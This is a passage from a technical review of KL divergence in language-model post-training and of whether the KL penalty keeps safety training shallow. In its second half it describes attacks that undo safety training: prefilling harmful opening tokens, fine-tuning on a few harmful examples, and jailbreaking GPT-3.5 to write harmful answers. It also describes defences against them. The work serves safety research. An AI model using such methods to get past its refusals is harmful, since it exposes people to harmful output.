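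For the families that release all their checkpoints, the published evidence is indirect. *Tulu 3* reports that the KL divergence stayed "well below 1" throughout RLVR on the 70-billion-parameter model, probably because of a low learning rate. That figure is measured from the DPO model, so it excludes any change made during SFT or DPO. *Olmo 3* compares the benchmark scores, but not the divergences, of 1,000-step RLVR runs started from the SFT and DPO checkpoints.

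*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures OLMo 2's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, stage by stage. On a story-writing task, the training stages reduced it.

| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Measured by branching factor, SFT narrowed the smaller model's choices more than DPO did, while DPO narrowed the larger model's choices more. Branching factor is not a substitute for KL, because a model can swap one set of likely words for another without narrowing its choices. Still, the reversal within one model family is a reason not to assume that SFT always has the larger effect.

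Anyone with these checkpoints could measure the contributions directly. With DPO between SFT and RLVR, the decomposition gains a term:

KL(final‖base) = KL(final‖DPO) + average ln(DPO/SFT) + average ln(SFT/base),

where both averages are over the final model's responses. The measurement would take four steps:

1. Sample responses from the final model at temperature 1, on prompts that cover ordinary conversation as well as the training tasks.
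2. Calculate the log-probability of every token under the base, SFT, DPO and final models.
3. Average the differences between successive models. They add up exactly to the final model's divergence from the base.
4. Sample from the SFT and DPO models as well and score those responses in the same way, to find each stage's own divergence and the distance from the base at each point.

A thousand prompts with 1,000-token responses would require scoring a million tokens per checkpoint for each set of samples, which takes little compute for a 7-billion-parameter model.

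The choice of prompts would affect the result. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that after GRPO on Countdown puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's divergence from its starting point was 0.376 on those puzzles but only 0.040 to 0.052 on mathematics, science and reading questions. The divergence measured for a training stage can therefore be several times larger or smaller depending on how closely the test prompts resemble that stage's training data.

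Prompt format is a harder problem. Assistant prompts put special markers around each message, and these may not appear in a base model's training data. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which compares the variety of responses across the four OLMo 2 7B stages, gives the base model plain text and the others their chat format. Doing the same for KL would give the models different inputs. But adding the markers for the base model could inflate the divergence, because some of it would come from the unfamiliar format. Reporting both versions would show how much the choice of format matters. The token that ends a response also needs separate treatment. If the base model gives it a probability of 0.1% and the SFT model gives it 99%, that token alone contributes 6.9 nats.

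Olmo 3 would be the best test case. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, all trained from one base model. They include the SFT, DPO and final versions of a reasoning model and of an ordinary assistant, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Applying the same measurement to these checkpoints could show how far reinforcement learning moves a model with and without earlier SFT.

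### When reinforcement learning could account for more

A light SFT stage, like the one that began DeepSeek-R1's training, leaves the model with more to learn in later training. The model may have to learn the format and tone of an assistant through reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's early dialogue models probably did in part.

Self-SFT's divergences were still 7 to 26 times those of GRPO, although training on the model's own outputs should also shorten the distance. One likely reason is that the models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of at most five responses per prompt. Memorising one of its own responses can move a model a long way. If the starting model gave each of a response's 200 tokens a probability of 60%, a model that reproduces that response every time has a divergence of 102 nats. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass, forgetting fell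 to little or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted the loss instead. Their method, PEAR, counts a token in an SFT example more heavily if the model would be likely to write what follows it. GRPO changed the model's weights less after PEAR than after other forms of SFT, and most of the total change in weights came from the SFT stage. A better-prepared SFT model can thus raise SFT's share by leaving less for reinforcement learning to do. However, these are changes in weights, which may not be proportional to changes in KL.

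A very long RL run could also move a policy further than SFT does. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, a policy that has moved 12 to 32 times less than an SFT model would match it after about 3.5 to 6 times as many steps. It might never do so if the divergence levels off, as it did in Lambert's OLMo 2 run with verifiable rewards.

If reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, SFT contributes none of the distance from that model, but the total isn't necessarily smaller. *DeReason* (2026) compares runs from a base model and from its SFT version. The base model started with an entropy of about 2.0 and the SFT model with 0.30. Reinforcement learning brought the base model's entropy below 0.10, lower than in the run that began with SFT. If the base model had spread its probability evenly over about seven tokens, this drop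 would mean a divergence of 1.9 nats per token. Real next-token distributions are uneven, so the actual divergence could be much lower or higher.

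## Do the measurements support the claim that the KL penalty keeps safety training shallow?

A chat model's safety training is often easy to undo. One explanation is that the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a base model that would comply with harmful requests, so training suppresses the harmful behaviour without removing it. The measurements support part of this explanation. In several released chat models, training changed the opening tokens of a response much more than the later ones, a pattern researchers call shallow alignment. But nobody has shown that the penalty causes this pattern, and there is better evidence for other causes.

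### Where the claim comes from

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to avoid toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, though its weights barely changed. The internal vectors that promote toxic words remained, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger seven of these vectors by ten, the score rose back to 0.458. They hypothesised that the KL term kept the changes small and spread them across all layers.

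They did not test this by training with a different coefficient. Their run was also short, converging after about 6,000 pairs, which alone could explain why the weights moved so little.

*Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more formal argument, in which a regularised objective limits the KL divergence from the pretraining distribution. The ordinary RLHF objective implies a similar limit. If rewards differ by at most R, the optimal policy's divergence from its reference is at most R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, the limit is 50 nats.

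A much smaller change can make a model safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models and their base models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Model family | Harmful answers, base model | Harmful answers, chat model | Minimum KL(chat‖base) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 2.1% | 1.8 |

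The last column measures only whether an answer is harmful, so the full divergences must be larger. Still, a model can stop complying while staying well within a limit of 50 nats.

The table also supports the premise that base models usually comply, though not always. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when given a plain prompt and all of them, often clumsily, when the prompt described a polite assistant.

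### Divergence by position in a harmful answer

To see where in a response training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took three steps:

1. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions.
2. They gave the chat model and its base model the same instruction and the same opening part of the answer.
3. They calculated KL(chat‖base) for the next token and averaged it at each position.

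For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues show this in a plot but don't give the values.

These curves can't be compared with the divergence in a PPO log, which is averaged over the policy's own responses. For harmful instructions, those responses are nearly always refusals. The curves are measured on harmful answers that neither of the compared models wrote, so adding up the values along an answer does not give KL(π‖ρ).

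*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI, the divergence fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. A related analysis in the paper compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model. If the divergence was measured on the same pair, part of it comes from the difference between the two versions.

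A divergence of 0.5 nats per token is not small, since it exceeds the 0.29 to 0.38 nats of OpenAI's final summarisation models at their maximum length. It also casts doubt on a remark by Qi and colleagues that most of the KL "budget" for safety goes on the first few tokens, because later tokens can contribute more in total even though each changes less. If the first five tokens contributed 1.8 nats each and the next 95 contributed 0.5 each, the first five would account for only 9 of 56.5 nats, or 16%.

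A divergence of this size also does not make the later tokens safe. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens their base model favoured more than the chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A chat model can therefore differ from its base in style at every position and still continue a harmful answer.

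Shallowness is common, but later papers show that safety training doesn't always produce it. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports divergence that is high in the first few tokens and then falls quickly for three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer, and that model stays well separated from its base throughout the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make reasoning models safer, and its divergence on safety prompts also stays high throughout the response.

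### How many tokens change rank

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure, based on how the base model ranks each token that a chat model chooses. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. A position is unshifted if the base model, given the same context, also ranks the chosen token first, marginal if it ranks the token second or third, and shifted if it ranks the token lower.

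*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the count on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, for one model trained with SFT and another with GRPO.

| Work and model | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | SFT only | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | SFT only | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |
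| *The Imitation Game*, SFT | SFT only | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game*, GRPO | GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat has more shifted tokens than Vicuna, although both have the same base model and only Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with RLHF. If a KL penalty were the main reason chat models stay near their base, one might expect the opposite. The comparison is loose, because the two models learned from different data and the RLHF penalty normally applies only to the distance from the SFT model. But it shows that a model can keep most of the base model's top choices after ordinary SFT, which has no KL penalty.

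Token ranks can also miss large changes in probability. If training raises a token's probability from 40% to 99.9% and the base model already ranked it first, the position counts as unshifted, although its KL divergence is about 0.9 nats. Only 200 of the 1,000 prompts tested for harmful behaviour, so the shares of shifted and unshifted positions mostly describe ordinary answers. Refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry" were among the tokens that shifted often.

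Lin and colleagues also found that KL divergence fell as the response went on. They measured it on the chat model's own replies, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers. The base model readily continues the chat model's replies, and the chat model readily continues harmful answers. Both results suggest that the opening of a response largely determines what either model writes next.

### Does the penalty leave later tokens unchanged?

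In theory, a KL penalty with a small β should not keep safety training shallow. The formula for the optimal policy also holds partway through a response, where it applies to possible continuations instead of whole responses. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the reference policy breaks off and refuses 5% of the time, and that the reward model scores this refusal one point above a complete harmful answer.

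| β | How often the ideal policy recovers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

InstructGPT used a KL coefficient of 0.02, and Anthropic's early dialogue models used 0.001. At those values, the ideal policy would almost always recover after starting a harmful response, provided the reward model scored the recovery higher. With a large coefficient, it would be likely to continue.

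Real training doesn't get that far, because a policy that refuses from the first word hardly ever writes a harmful opening. If it writes one in every 10,000 responses, it has almost no chance to learn from the reward for recovering. The KL penalty becomes just as weak, because even 50 nats of divergence after such openings would add only 0.005 nats to the average. Qi and colleagues similarly attribute shallow alignment to the lack of any training signal after a harmful opening. They add that people writing SFT examples would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse.

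They also made the Llama base model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model appear safe just by raising the probability of a few refusal phrases, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach a similar conclusion from the gradients, which determine how much each token contributes to learning. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well. Tokens that a model predicts confidently produce small gradients, so training concentrates on the opening. Their argument covers SFT, which has no KL penalty, as well as DPO. But their proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of each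 later token, and in their measurements on Llama models the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. At that value their bound no longer implies any reduction in the gradient, so the proof supports the idea but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

Young (2026) examines what happens once a response's harmfulness is settled. The gradient at each position is the covariance between the expected harm and the direction in which training would push the next token. When no later token can change the expected harm, this covariance is zero, so the gradient provides no signal to change the continuation. In this analysis, too, safety training is shallow even without a KL penalty.

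Where the reward gives no gradient, even a tiny KL penalty is the only training signal, and it pulls the model towards the reference. This is a possible defence of the original claim, but removing the penalty would leave no signal to make the later tokens safer. The penalty could matter only by undoing changes that spill over from training on other text, since all responses share the same weights. Those changes might have made the later tokens safer or less safe.

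### Changing the depth by changing the data

Qi and colleagues also deepened a model's shallow safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and half the time they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

The divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions of harmful answers. Attacks that supplied five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, while the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The fine-tuning had no KL penalty, so the experiment changed both the data and the objective. The data is more likely to be the cause, because ordinary SFT has no penalty either and still tends to produce shallow safety training.

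*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers further evidence that the depth of safety training depends on the training method. It compares standard DPO with a curriculum that introduces the training data in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, the average suppression of unsafe tokens on the paper's measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum.

More distance from the base model did not make safety training permanent, however. The deepened Llama model lost less of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety training. In the original chat model, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the output most at the first few tokens.

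A constraint similar to a KL penalty prevented most of this damage. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the model close to the original chat model, tightly for the first five tokens and loosely after that. After longer fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Whether such a constraint weakens or protects safety depends on whether the reference is a base model that complies with harmful requests or a chat model that refuses them.

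### What an average over prompts leaves out

Few, if any, of the prompts used to measure a published divergence may be harmful requests. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful and the average divergence is 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any behaviour, averaged over all the prompts, to 10 percentage points. But if all the divergence comes from the harmful prompts, it averages 2 nats on those prompts, and the inequality no longer limits how much the model's behaviour on them can change.

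*SAVeR²* reports high divergence on safety prompts and very low divergence on general ones, so a low average can hide extensive safety training. A high average could equally come entirely from the style of ordinary answers.

The problem is worse when the harmful prompts are not in the set. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) sets out why, using an approximation for a small change u in the model's weights:

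average KL ≈ ½ uᵀF u.

The matrix F measures how strongly each direction of change affects responses to the training prompts. A change that hardly affects those responses adds almost nothing to the KL, however much it affects responses to other prompts. The paper applies this to its own models, which were trained with a safety instruction in the prompt. Their small logged divergences put no limit on how much unsafe behaviour could change in ordinary chat without that instruction.

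A small divergence in a training log doesn't show that a model has stayed close to its base on harmful requests, which weakens the case for the claim. The case against it is also weaker, because a penalty that has little effect on average could still limit how far the model moves on those requests.

The KL penalty could limit how far training shifts a model towards refusing borderline requests, where the reward model is nearly indifferent, but hardly affects clearly harmful ones. In the least favourable case, the reference is the Llama base model itself, which gives harmful answers 68.6% of the time. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would still give them more than 5% of the time only if the reward model scored refusals less than 0.19 points above harmful answers. On a log-odds scale, that means preferring the refusal no more than 55% of the time. At β = 0.001, the gap would have to be below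 0.004 points. Llama-2-7B-Chat's 0% rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI also shows that its training was able to change whether the model complied.

### Closeness without a binding penalty

The KL penalty probably did not constrain the model in several of the RLHF runs described earlier, including Anthropic's, so it probably did not keep safety training shallow in those runs. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, in which models stay close to their base for other reasons and this closeness leaves harmful behaviour easy to elicit.

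On-policy training is one such reason, because a model that learns only from its own responses mostly makes some of them more common and others rarer. Bai and colleagues suggested that their RLHF runs changed the policy much as best-of-n sampling from the initial model would. Best-of-n can remove harmful answers by selecting refusals, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from an opening it never samples. Short runs could have a similar effect. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO's model, trained without a KL penalty, also stayed near its base at most token positions, although it measured this on mathematics and science questions, not on harmful requests.

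This version of the claim fits the measurements better, but it changes what developers should do. Lowering β would do little to deepen safety training, while training on responses that start badly and then recover has already deepened it.

A direct test would train two models from the same SFT checkpoint on the same safety data, one with the usual penalty and one without, and measure how far each diverges from the base model on the same harmful answers. If the divergence fell with token position in the same way for both, the penalty would not be what keeps the training shallow. No such comparison appears to have been published.
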